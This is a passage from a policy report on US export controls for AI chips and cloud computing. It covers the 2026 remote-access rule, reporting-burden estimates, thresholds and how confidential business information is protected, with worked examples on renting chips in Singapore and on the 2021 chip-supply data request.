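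In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS still has to handle the applications and enforce the rule, and because it has publicly distanced itself from the text, companies may wonder how it will interpret the unclear parts.

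Representative John Moolenaar, who introduced the House version of the GAIN AI Act, welcomed the rule as an important step against loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). But Morrison Foerster objects that BIS also makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. A provider that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could therefore face questions about rentals it thought were lawful.

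The clearest early consequences have come from a different measure, BIS's addition of seven companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List. Suppliers need a license to send controlled American products to the foreign firms on this list. The seven include Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips, and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix. Malaysia's investment agency will tell all data center operators in the country not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them services, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

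Malaysia's advice is broader than the Entity List, which restricts the supply of products but doesn't directly forbid a Malaysian landlord from renting out a room. The advice is also easier to follow than the remote-access rule, because a data center can look up seven names in a few minutes but may need weeks to find out who is behind an unlisted customer.

The case shows why that is hard. Tan cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by YTL, a Malaysian company. If so, YTL might have checked its tenant and found only a Malaysian firm with a Singapore parent. The November rule covers indirect access, and BIS requires the owner, the operator or "other party making the transfer" to get a license for a later change of use. Each of the three companies could reasonably think that this duty belonged to one of the others.

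The new license requirement will probably also shift business toward American providers. Malaysia had 55 data centers in operation in November and had approved 117 in all, so many still need chips. An American company can equip its data centers there while the exporter files monthly reports, but a Malaysian rival has to wait for a license. Tan's newspaper, The Business Times, has reported that the curbs are tilting the country's data centers toward "American giants". BIS wrote the rule for security reasons, but it also moves small Malaysian companies further back in the queue for chips.

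It is too early to tell whether Chinese companies have lost access to much computing power. The deadline for existing data centers is two months away, and BIS could grant many of the licenses.

### The Cloud Security Act

The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily. Providers can already contact the authorities, but they take a risk if they hand over a customer's details without a legal demand.

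The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. It makes exceptions, such as when the customer consents, someone's life is in danger, or the provider has to protect its own rights or property. A suspicion that a customer is training a model for a Chinese company doesn't clearly fit any of them. The provider may also have promised confidentiality in its contract. If it reports a suspicion that is wrong, a large customer could leave and sue.

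Banks have had protection of this kind for decades. American law shields a bank from claims by customers when the bank reports a suspicious transaction, and forbids it to tell the customer about the report. But competing banks must all file such reports, whereas a cloud provider that reported a customer under a voluntary system would give up revenue that a less careful competitor might gain.

The bill wouldn't require providers to look for signs of misuse, so voluntary reports would come mostly from those that already do. These reports could still be useful, because providers see things that export documents don't contain. For example, a provider might notice that a customer registered as a Thai retailer always logs in from China, or that an account runs its chips at full speed nonstop for two months. But the bill would be a poor substitute for the customer identification duties in the January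 2024 proposal.

### Renting 4,000 chips in Singapore

The 4,000 H200s in Singapore have a combined TPP of:

4,000 × 15,832 = 63,328,000

That is more than five times the November threshold. The data center belongs to a Singapore company, and the customer's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. Assuming that the customer has no military ties and wants to train a language model, the different rules and proposals would have these results:

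| Rule or proposal | Who must ask about the customer | Who must file | Who must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules before November 2026 | Nobody specifically, beyond screening for barred companies and uses | Nobody | Nobody |
| January 2024 proposal | Nobody, unless the Singapore company resells an American cloud | Nobody, because the training run is too small | Nobody, unless identity checks fail or Commerce bars the customer |
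| September 2024 proposal | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| November 2026 rule | The chip seller and the data center | The seller before delivery; the data center for a later change of use | Either one, if it has no license |
| Cloud Security Act | Nobody | Nobody, though a provider may report a suspicion | Nobody |

Under the November rule, much depends on when the chips arrive. If the seller still has them, it needs a license because they are going to Singapore and the buyer isn't American. If the seller knows about the Shenzhen company, it needs a license for that reason too. The seller has to ask the data center who will use the chips, and the data center has to ask its customer. If BIS refuses the license, the seller can't deliver.

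Now suppose the chips have been in Singapore since 2025, serving local banks, and the Shenzhen company's subsidiary offers to rent them all from January 2027. The seller is not involved. The data center must trace the customer's ownership and get a license before it provides more than 12 million TPP. Without a license, it can rent the subsidiary at most 757 of the 4,000 chips. That number would be lower if the data center had other Chinese customers and BIS counted them together.

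If the subsidiary had already been renting the chips when the rule came out, the data center could apply for a license but would have to receive it by February 17. Otherwise, it would have to cut the rental to 757 chips. If the customer said it used the chips only to recommend products in an online shop, the data center would not need a license, but it would have to decide whether to believe the customer.

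The result is different if the subsidiary rents 4,000 H200s in Virginia instead, because delivering chips to Virginia is not an export and BIS's summary limits the new restrictions to overseas data centers. The January 2024 proposal would at least have required the American provider to identify this customer and keep a record of it. The rule that replaced that approach has no such requirement, so a Chinese company may now find it easier to rent a large cluster in the United States than in Singapore.

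## What reporting costs, and how the cost is estimated

Tracing a customer's owners, listing remote users and proving that no American order is late all take staff time. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, a US agency must estimate that time before it can demand the information. BIS's estimate for the January 2026 chip rule is far too low because it counts the time needed to fill in the application form but leaves out most of the work of gathering the information.

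### How agencies count the hours

An agency that wants to use a new form, or keep using an old one, must ask the public for comments. *Entity List and Unverified List Requests* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), shows the usual timetable. BIS took comments for 60 days from February 27, 2026, then for another 30 days in May. The second period comes when the agency sends the form to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews regulations. If OMB approves the form, it assigns a control number that is valid for up to three years. The government can't penalize anyone for ignoring a form without a valid number.

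The Act normally applies to questions put to ten or more people. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, but under OMB's rules, any reporting requirement in a general regulation counts as applying to at least ten people, so chip reporting rules also need OMB's approval.

The arithmetic is simple:

**Hours a year = respondents × reports a year × hours per report**

**Cost a year = hours a year × hourly wage**

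A standard notice from the Office of Information Resources Management includes in its estimate of hours the time spent reading the instructions, searching records, gathering data and checking the result. By that definition, the estimate should also include the time spent assembling evidence for a license application.

BIS's estimates for its own forms vary enormously:

| What people send BIS | Number a year | Time for each | Total hours |
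|---|---|---|---|
| Requests about two lists of restricted foreign companies | 20 | 15 hours | 300 |
| A voluntary form that includes online tips | 660 | 2 hours 50 minutes | 1,870 |
| Evidence that a product is available from other countries | 2 | 255 hours | 510 |
| Various licensing and enforcement reports | 2,224,151 | 5 seconds to 4 hours | 97,456 |
| New applications under the January 2026 chip rule | 100 | 29.7 minutes | 28.3, according to BIS |

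The dollar figures can mislead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates that the form that includes online tips has an annual cost to the public of zero, although it expects people to spend 1,870 hours on it. That makes sense only if BIS counts the money people pay out but not the value of their time. At $100 an hour, a round figure for skilled office staff, their time would be worth $187,000.

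### One hundred applications

In the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security assumed that companies would file 100 more license applications a year, since they are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. It put the time for each at 29.7 minutes:

100 × 29.7 = 2,970 minutes = 49.5 hours

BIS nevertheless states an increase of 28.3 hours and doesn't explain the difference. Its figure would fit 100 applications at 17 minutes each, or 57 applications at 29.7 minutes, but neither assumption appears in the rule. BIS also lists shorter times for other paperwork, such as ten minutes for a licensing report and three for an export filing, but adding those would raise the total above 49.5 hours. The 28.3 figure is most likely a mistake or a number left over from an earlier draft. BIS had little reason to catch it, because it considered the increase small enough to fit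 within its existing estimates for the form.

The missing 21 hours matter much less than the 29.7 minutes, which is the Bureau of Industry and Security's estimate for completing its general application form, whatever the product. The same figure appears in the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a rule that only postponed some restrictions on companies tied to blacklisted firms. Half an hour may be a fair average for a company that ships machine parts and has applied many times before.

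BIS estimates that an exporter spends half an hour on each application, which is a strange figure for AI chips. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million of them to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee's announcement doesn't include the number of applications, but if there had been 100, each would have covered an average of 34,000 chips, worth about $1 billion at $30,000 apiece.

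### What the estimate leaves out

BIS has no separate estimate in the rule for gathering the data on American orders and factory capacity, but it has one for a similar task. It invites companies to submit evidence that foreign competitors sell a controlled product, which may show that the control has become pointless. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Info on Foreign Goods for Export Tweaks*, a summary of the BIS notice, gives the time as 255 hours per response. If evidence on American supply took as long for every chip application:

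100 × 255 = 25,500 hours

25,500 × $100 = $2,550,000

That is about 900 times the increase BIS stated. It is probably too high, because Nvidia and AMD would file most of the applications and could use the same evidence more than once. If each of them compiled it afresh every quarter, the total would be:

2 × 4 × 255 = 2,040 hours, or $204,000

Customer checks are harder to reuse. Each new Chinese buyer has its own security arrangements and list of remote users, and the exporter has to get the details from the buyer. A company selling to Tencent for the second time would have less to do, but it would still need to ask whether anything had changed.

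BIS expects the laboratory tests to cause only a "minimal" increase in paperwork. Its estimate includes the exporter's time to report the results, about ten minutes a submission, but not the laboratory's fee. Every shipment needs a test, so if one license covered ten shipments, the exporter would spend 100 minutes on laboratory reports, more than three times as long as BIS allows for the license application. These reports belong to a collection that covers many other export duties. The figures in PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks OK to Keep Tracking Export Shenanigans* imply an average of under three minutes per respondent across that collection, so a few hundred laboratory reports would barely change the total.

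These costs are small compared with the sales. BIS approved more than 879,000 chips for China. Even the high estimate of $2.55 million comes to about $2.90 per chip, and each chip sells for about $30,000. BIS's estimate is wrong, but the cost of paperwork is still a poor reason to drop the supply test.

Waiting could cost more. If a seller had $300 million of finished chips in a warehouse and paid 6 percent interest on the money tied up in them, each week of delay would cost:

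$300,000,000 × 0.06 ÷ 52 ≈ $346,000

A burden estimate excludes what a seller loses while waiting for BIS to decide, because the seller isn't doing paperwork during that time. In a shortage, though, the seller might avoid the loss by selling the chips to someone else.

BIS also did not publish an analysis of the rule's effect on small businesses. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires one only when an agency must propose a rule and take comments before adopting it, and export control law let BIS skip that step. The rule was also exempt from President Trump's order that agencies repeal old regulations to make room for new ones, on the ground that its main benefit was to national security. The exporters BIS had in mind are mostly very large, so a small-business analysis might have shown little. Public comments would have been more useful, because companies could have told BIS how long the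 work takes.

### What makes a rule expensive

The time a company spends on reporting depends partly on how often it must report. The September 2024 proposal would have required quarterly notices from companies with very large models or clusters, while the November 2026 rule requires monthly reports on chips sent to American companies in five countries. If each report takes five hours, that is 20 hours a year under a quarterly rule and 60 under a monthly one. But under the 2024 proposal, companies would have spent more time on follow-up questions than on the notices. BIS would have followed each notice with questions about security, model weights and test results, which a company couldn't answer by copying its previous notice.

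The cost also depends on how far a duty runs down the chain of resellers. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* describes the January 2024 proposal as imposing significant obligations on American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. Suppose an American provider has 50 foreign resellers with 200 customers each, and an identity check takes half an hour:

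50 × 0.5 = 25 hours to check the resellers

50 × 200 × 0.5 = 5,000 hours to check their customers

The resellers would do most of the second job, but the provider would have to supervise them and might pay for the checks through lower margins. Leaving the resellers out would save nearly all of these hours, but it would also let a customer avoid identification by renting through a reseller, so this is one of the harder costs to cut.

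Some duties overlap. An American company that ships chips from the United States to its own data center in Malaysia has to make an export filing, keep records for five years and send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the monthly reports. Many of the same facts go into each. Ownership checks overlap too. The November rule already requires companies to look for owners in countries of concern. Unless BIS again extends its suspension of the affiliates rule, exporters will also have to look for ties to blacklisted companies from January 10, 2027. A company can gather most of this information once, but it needs someone who understands which facts matter for each rule.

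A rule can also raise costs without adding a form. Foundries and chip packagers must presume that certain advanced chips from less established designers are restricted data center chips unless they can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule gives them fewer ways to do so, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A foundry that can no longer use its usual method may have to apply for a license, find other evidence or turn the customer away.

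Liability for mistakes probably has the largest effect on how carefully a company prepares its answers. Under the September 2024 proposal, a company that failed to report risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison for the person responsible, according to Mayer Brown (2024). The civil fine alone for a false statement in an application to export $300 million of chips could reach $600 million. An exporter facing that risk has good reason to spend more than 29.7 minutes on the application. It will have lawyers and accountants check the evidence, and may ask TSMC for written assurances about factory capacity.

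### How thresholds limit the burden

A government can cut most of these costs by exempting small companies. Computing power is concentrated in a few firms, so a threshold can remove many respondents while keeping most of the chips in view. Take an invented market of 1,000 cloud providers. Of these, 850 own an average of 100 H200s, 110 own an average of 2,000, 34 own an average of 15,000, and the largest six own an average of 400,000. Suppose a reporting duty takes each covered firm 200 hours a year:

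| Minimum number of H200s | Firms covered | Hours a year | Share of all chips covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200,000 | 100% |
| 758 | 150 | 30,000 | 97% |
| 5,000 | 40 | 8,000 | 91% |
| 50,500 | 6 | 1,200 | 75% |

The first step is worthwhile because it exempts 850 firms and leaves only 3 percent of the chips unmonitored. The last step saves only 6,800 hours and exempts another 34 firms, which together own half a million chips. A customer who wanted to hide its activity would then have a lot of unmonitored computing power available.

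The lowest and highest of these thresholds match real ones. The November 2026 rule applies from the 758th H200, and the September 2024 proposal would have applied from about the 50,500th. A provider could have found out whether the 2024 proposal covered it by counting its own chips, but the November threshold counts only the computing power that a data center provides to companies tied to countries of concern. A Malaysian data center with 5,000 H200s and no Chinese customers is below the November threshold, but it can only know that by checking who owns its customers. It doesn't have to apply for a license, but the threshold does little to reduce the cost of the checks.

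Fixed thresholds also become stricter as chips improve. Exceeding the November threshold takes 758 H200s but only 201 B300s, and it would take only about 100 chips twice as fast as a B300. A data center that buys the same number of chips every few years could exceed the threshold without gaining any customers. BIS would have to keep raising the threshold to cover the same firms.

President Biden's order covered clusters with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Mayer Brown notes that BIS raised this threshold to 300 in its September 2024 proposal. The change would have exempted clusters with slower networks, though few of those were likely to meet the other test of 10²⁰ operations per second.

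### Small providers

Industry groups objected to the January 2024 proposal on customer identification. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about harm to a wide range of companies and to internet users' privacy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, agreed with the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American servers, but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. If so, even a modest cost would be hard to justify.

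Small providers had more reason to complain, because the identification duties applied to providers of any size. Much of the cost of such a program is fixed, because someone has to write the procedures, train the staff and certify the program every year, whether the company has 50 foreign customers or 50,000. Suppose this takes a small provider 500 hours a year, or $50,000. If the provider's annual revenue is $2 million, the program uses 2.5 percent of it. A provider with $10 billion in revenue could spend 100 times as much, and that would be only 0.05 percent of its revenue. The small provider could have asked for an exemption, but it would first have needed a good program for preventing abuse, which also costs money.

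The same complaint would have been weak against the September 2024 proposal. At $30,000 each, the 50,500 H200s needed to reach its cluster threshold would cost about $1.5 billion. Its threshold for training a model was also high. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed for the Singapore cluster, 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million hours of H100 time, since the H100 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H200. At the mid-October rental price:

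70,000,000 × $2.74 ≈ $192 million

A company that can pay for either can afford a quarterly form.

The November 2026 rule is somewhere in between. At late November prices, 200 B300s bring in about $19 million a year, so a data center that crosses the threshold earns more than that from customers tied to countries of concern. A $50,000 program would cost less than 0.3 percent of that revenue. A data center with fewer than 200 B300s can't cross the threshold unless it is linked to others. The hardest case is a medium-sized operator with only local customers, which earns nothing from Chinese companies but still has to check who owns each large customer.

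Exempting providers below a minimum size would have removed most of the burden that the January 2024 proposal placed on small companies. The government would have lost little information about the training of large AI models. But the proposal was also meant to identify foreign hackers, who can attack American targets from a single cheap server, and small providers were among the most important sources of information for that purpose.

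## Commercial confidentiality

When the US Commerce Department asked chip makers about their orders, inventories and customers in 2021, the companies objected mainly to disclosing confidential business information rather than to the time needed to answer. This is commercial information, such as prices and customer names, that a firm keeps secret and the law protects to some degree. American law protects it fairly well from rivals and journalists but much less from Congress, and it doesn't stop the government from using the information itself.

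### Which facts are sensitive

| Fact | Who could use it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' names and shares of sales | Rival sellers, the customers themselves, foreign governments | A rival learns whom to approach, a big customer learns how much the seller needs it, and a government learns whom to put under pressure |
| Prices | Other customers | They ask for the same discount |
| Order volumes and stocks | Customers, investors | Customers facing a seller with full warehouses wait for a lower price, and investors can estimate revenue early |
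| Delivery dates | The customer's rivals | They can guess when its new data center or product will be ready |
| Production yields | Customers, rival foundries | They can work out what each chip costs to make |

Yield is the share of the chips on a silicon wafer that work. If a wafer costs $18,000 to process and holds 60 large chips, each working chip costs $600 at a yield of 50 percent and $375 at 80 percent. A customer that learned of the improvement would ask for part of the saving.

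*Seoul moves to mediate after Korean chipmakers fall under US pressure*, a 2021 Korean news report from Daum, gives the example of Samsung, which makes chips to order for Qualcomm. If Qualcomm's share of that business became public, TSMC would see where Samsung was weak, and Qualcomm could bargain harder.

Makers of memory chips feared leaks more than foundries did. *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) quotes a person briefed on the matter who said a leak would make it "really easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another". Buyers can switch memory suppliers because one memory design goes into many devices, but a made-to-order chip is hard to move to another factory. By the same reasoning, Nvidia has less to fear than a memory maker, because customers with software written for its chips can't switch quickly. If Nvidia's prices are as uniform as it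 says, a leaked price would also give other customers little to bargain with.

### The 2021 data request

In 2021, a shortage of mostly ordinary chips idled American car plants. The Commerce Department spent months asking chip makers how they divided their supply among customers, but many companies refused to share business data, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). On September 23, the day of a government meeting with TSMC, Samsung, Intel and others, the department gave the industry 45 days to answer a questionnaire. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she might use the Defense Production Act to compel companies that didn't respond.

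The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) had 13 questions for companies that made or sold chips and 13 for companies that bought them. The bureau asked sellers which products had the largest backlogs and, for each product, its sales in the past month, where it was made, its three largest customers and their shares of its sales. It also asked about delivery times, stocks, plans to expand, and how companies divided their supply when demand exceeded capacity. It asked buyers how much they would purchase in the next six months if there were no shortage, and how much they actually expected to get.

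The department questioned both buyers and sellers, partly to find "potential inconsistent demand signals". If a carmaker needs 100,000 chips but orders that number from each of three distributors, planning to cancel two of the orders, the distributors together see demand for 300,000. An official who has the carmaker's answer as well as the distributors' can correct the figure.

A company with confidential information could file two versions of its submission. In the confidential version, it marked the sensitive pages and gave a legal reason for keeping them private. It left that information out of the other version, which was posted on a public website.

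On October 5 South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, told the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, that the request was too broad and included "some key corporate secrets of our companies", according to KED Global. Tai promised to raise the concern within the American government. Daum's report suggested that Washington could use the answers to press Korean companies to invest more in the United States.

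Taiwan's government was more accommodating. It said it respected American law but would help companies that received "unreasonable requests" (Reuters, *Taiwan, on chip information request, says respects US laws*, 2021). Its economy ministry added that chip makers would not hand over trade secrets without their customers' consent (Taipei Times, 2021). The economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, said American officials had promised that the data would not leak (Taiwan News).

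Alex Fai, a senior lawmaker in the opposition Kuomintang party, was not satisfied. He said that TSMC could lose its competitive edge if it disclosed its manufacturing process, orders and inventory, and that the government would surely have refused the same request from Beijing, according to the Taipei Times. The form did include questions about orders and inventory, but its questions about the manufacturing process covered only the types of technology and material a company used and how long each stage took.

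TSMC filed on November 5, three days early. Jeong's *TSMC Submits Semiconductor Data to US Government* reports that it submitted two confidential files and a public one that it left mostly blank. The public file gave annual sales, including a forecast of $56.6 billion for 2021, similar to one TSMC had already given investors. Samsung said its contracts did not allow it to disclose customer information, so it had submitted none. SK Hynix said it had answered in a way that protected its customers' trust. The Nation Thailand's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021) adds that Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, cited nondisclosure agreements when it withheld details of its backlog and recent sales. Lee and Yang report that Tower described its customers only by industry.

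Sixty-seven companies had filed by November 9, about 40 of them publicly, and most of the public filings left out customer information, according to ETNews' *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC*. By then the department had backed down and told companies they could give figures by industry instead of by customer. Raimondo had called the heads of all the major chip producers. In Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*, she said she was optimistic about the answers but repeated the threat to force companies to provide the data.

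TSMC and Samsung said they had disclosed no customer information, even though they could have filed it in confidence. A voluntary request doesn't release a company from its contracts. An order under the Defense Production Act might have made disclosure easier, because the Act protects companies from damages claims when they comply.

### What the department learned

More than 150 companies, including nearly every major chip maker, eventually answered the US Department of Commerce's request for information on the chip supply chain. The department published its findings in January as *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022). Median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019. For the chips that were hardest to get, buyers' median stock had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. A factory with so little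 stock could not keep running if a plant overseas closed for two or three weeks.

The answers also showed that the worst shortages were in a few older types of chip, such as the simple controllers in cars and medical devices. The main bottleneck was the capacity to make wafers. The department said it would work with industry on those types of chip and look into claims of unusually high prices. It also went back to companies that had given little detail or had not answered.

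This was useful, and it exposed no company's secrets because the department published medians and chip types. But Raimondo had also wanted to know whether anyone was hoarding chips, which TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had blamed for worsening the shortage. The published results don't show whether anyone was. A median stock of under five days means the typical buyer wasn't hoarding the scarcest chips, but a few buyers with full warehouses would not have changed the median. The department also published nothing about which customers the chip makers served first.

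### How the law protects export records

The US Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, requires the government to keep confidential the records that companies give BIS under the export rules, unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. This protection covers license applications, the licenses themselves, and anything BIS obtains through a reporting rule or an investigation. It therefore applies to an exporter's claims about American orders and factory capacity under the January 2026 chip rule, and to the monthly reports under the November 2026 rule.

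Courts have applied such protection broadly. In 1985 a man named Lessner asked for a list of American holders of licenses to export to the Soviet Union. According to the court opinion, published on Justia, a license shows the purchaser, quantity and unit price. The judges refused him even the names, under an earlier export control law.

Within the government, BIS must share relevant information with other agencies that enforce export controls, and may share it with the remaining agencies case by case. In *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, the US Department of Justice similarly concluded that the earlier law barred release to the public but not to other federal agencies.

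The chairman of a congressional committee responsible for export controls, or its senior member from the other party, can request any license record, and BIS must provide it. The committee may not publish information a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has released such data several times. In October 2021 it voted to publish figures on two blacklisted Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. Over about six months, BIS had approved $61 billion of sales to Huawei and nearly $42 billion to the foundry SMIC. A later release showed that BIS had denied only 8 percent of the applications, according to the committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies*.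 The November 2026 release about Nvidia and AMD was more sensitive for the sellers because it gave their plans for a market where they compete with each other.

Since 2025 BIS has also had to send some records to Congress without being asked. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires it to report each year on certain license applications, including the names of the seller and buyer, the value of the sale and the decision. The first report was due in August 2026. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that the two committees receiving the reports could already request the same information.

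The reports cover only buyers that are in an arms-embargoed country and on either BIS's Entity List or its list of military end users. A license to sell H200s to a Chinese company on neither list would not appear, even if the Pentagon listed the company. But more people will now see the covered records, and a company has little remedy if they leak. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025) said the company could sue, but "the damage at that point has already been done".

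### Surveys, leaks and freedom of information

A different clause protects answers that the government compels under the Defense Production Act. The US Code's *§ 4555. Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* forbids publishing them if the company asks for confidentiality, unless the president decides that secrecy would be against the interest of national defense. Anyone who willfully breaks the rule risks a $10,000 fine or a year in prison.

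The clause covers only information the government obtains under that section. The 2021 request rested on an executive order instead, according to the US Department of Commerce (2021), so companies that answered voluntarily probably did not have this protection. They would have had it if Raimondo had carried out her threat.

Under the US Trade Secrets Act, any federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets, operations or sources of income without legal authority can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be removed from their job. The act doesn't compensate the company, and it doesn't apply to hackers who steal the information from government computers. It also doesn't protect information that another law allows officials to release. The export control act, for example, allows release if the Commerce Secretary finds that it is in the national interest.

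The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, but Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, when companies had been required to submit information, courts often let agencies withhold it only if its release was likely to cause "substantial competitive harm".

The Supreme Court dropped that test in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader, in which a newspaper sought to learn how much each grocery store received from food stamps. According to the US Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two other justices, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business from disclosure. He objected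 that the public should not lose a tool for examining relations between government and business "whenever government and business wish it so".

The 2021 answers would easily pass the majority's test because chip makers keep their customer lists private and the US Department of Commerce promised in *Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* to protect any confidential information.

The court left open whether private information stays protected if the government has not promised to keep it confidential. The US Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* advises agencies that it does, unless the government indicated when the information was submitted that it would be published. An agency that wants to publish the total number of chips each seller ships could say so on the form. If the form is voluntary, though, companies would probably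 leave the total blank.

To withhold information, an agency must usually still foresee that its release would harm an interest that the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about drug approval records, the Second Circuit held that this interest is the company's own commercial or financial interest in the information. A chip maker could show such harm more easily for next month's prices than for deliveries from five years ago.

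None of these laws prevents the government from acting on what it learns. In 2021, some in China worried that Washington would use the answers from TSMC and others to sanction Chinese firms, the Taipei Times reported. A guarantee against leaks would not have addressed that concern. One of the main purposes of the newer chip reports is to catch buyers that BIS wants to restrict.

### What a public notice could reveal

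The GAIN AI Act's public notices would reveal some of a seller's export plans. Under the U.S. Senate text, the certification rules may not require the seller to publish "commercially sensitive or proprietary information", including customers' names, contract terms, delivery schedules and prices. But the same text directs BIS to decide what sellers must disclose about planned exports so that Americans can use their right of first refusal.

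Quantity is not among the four examples. The word "including" means the list isn't complete, so a seller could argue that the size of an order is sensitive too. But an American buyer may ask for "the full quantity or a lesser quantity" on offer, which is hard to do without knowing how many chips there are. BIS would probably have to require disclosure of at least the model, the quantity and the deadline.

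If a notice offered 10,000 H200s at $30,000 each, investors would know of a possible $300 million sale before the seller reported any revenue. Rivals would know that a buyer in a country of concern, most likely China, wanted the chips. In May 2026 only about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s, so Huawei would know which few companies to approach.

Over time, readers could work out prices as well. If a seller's notices in one quarter added up to 40,000 chips and its accounts showed $1.1 billion in chip sales to China:

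$1,100,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = $27,500

The estimate would be wrong if some sales fell through or slipped into the next quarter, but it would be accurate enough for an American customer paying $30,000 to demand an explanation.

A notice could also reveal that the seller expects to have no backlog of American orders, since it can't get a license while it has one. American customers who had been paying high prices to secure a place in line might then push for a discount. This could cost the seller more than anything Huawei learned from the notice, because American sales are so much larger.

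Brookings argues that foreign chip makers could exploit the notices in their own negotiations, but it doesn't mention the Senate's list of protected facts. With customer names and prices hidden, a foreign competitor would learn mainly that a deal was near, and a Chinese buyer seeking a better offer from Huawei could already tell Huawei that. The argument is somewhat persuasive if BIS requires the notices to include quantities, and more persuasive against the September 2025 draft, which would have made sellers publish both quantity and price.

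The House bill does not list protected facts, and the American buyer has to see the seller's terms to accept them. BIS could let sellers publish a short notice and show the price only to American companies that sign a nondisclosure agreement. The Senate text would also allow this, since it restricts only public disclosure. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft are American buyers that design their own AI chips, so a seller might have to show its Chinese prices to a competitor. The seller could limit this risk by showing the prices only to the buyer's outside lawyers until the buyer committed to a quantity.

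### Cloud customers' privacy

Records of chip rentals can reveal a customer's plans as well as its identity. If a startup that normally rents 100 chips reserves 5,000 for two months, a rival who saw the record could guess that the startup is training a new model and roughly when it will finish. The January 2024 proposal would have had providers collect internet addresses and login times, which could show where and when an individual customer works.

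The export control act protects the lists of remote users that exporters send to BIS. The 2024 proposal would have kept most customer records out of government files by leaving them with the cloud provider, which may compete with the customer. Google and Microsoft, for example, rent computing power to AI developers and also build their own models. A provider that must ask why a customer wants 4,000 chips will learn something useful to its own AI team. The secrecy laws for officials do not cover providers, so a rule would have to require the provider to keep the answers within its compliance staff.

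### Could sales reports help sellers collude?

When sellers agree to keep prices high, each can gain by secretly selling more at a discount. They can police the agreement much better if they can see each other's sales. A government report that published every seller's prices and volumes could let them monitor each other without meeting.

The risk of collusion is greatest where there are few sellers. In 2021 Samsung and SK Hynix together held more than 70 percent of the memory market, according to The Nation Thailand. Both had pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing memory prices in the United States. The market for advanced AI chips also has few sellers, though Nvidia is so much larger than AMD that it has less need to collude.

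Publishing only totals doesn't always keep each company's figures confidential. Nvidia knows how many of the 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China were its own, so it can subtract to find AMD's number, and AMD can do the same. With three sellers, each would learn only the combined figure for the other two. If that figure rose, the third seller would know that at least one of them had sold more, but not which.

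Reports that only officials see don't create this problem unless they leak. Meetings between officials and several competitors are riskier because the companies may hear each other's plans. The Defense Production Act usually requires officials to get the Attorney General's approval before consulting companies about a voluntary agreement, and the Attorney General must consult the Federal Trade Commission. The 2021 questionnaire carried less of this risk because each company answered separately and kept its secrets out of the public version.

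Published prices would also let buyers see whether they were paying more than others. That benefit might be worth the risk in a market with many sellers, but with only two or three, BIS would do better to delay publication and leave out prices.

### Ways to report without exposing secrets

| Method | What it hides | What the regulator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Each company's figures, if enough similar companies report | Individual late orders, if it too receives only totals |
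| Delay | Current prices and plans, until publication | Nothing, if it gets the data at once and only the public waits |
| Sealed filing | Whatever the company marks as confidential | The help of outsiders who might spot a false figure |
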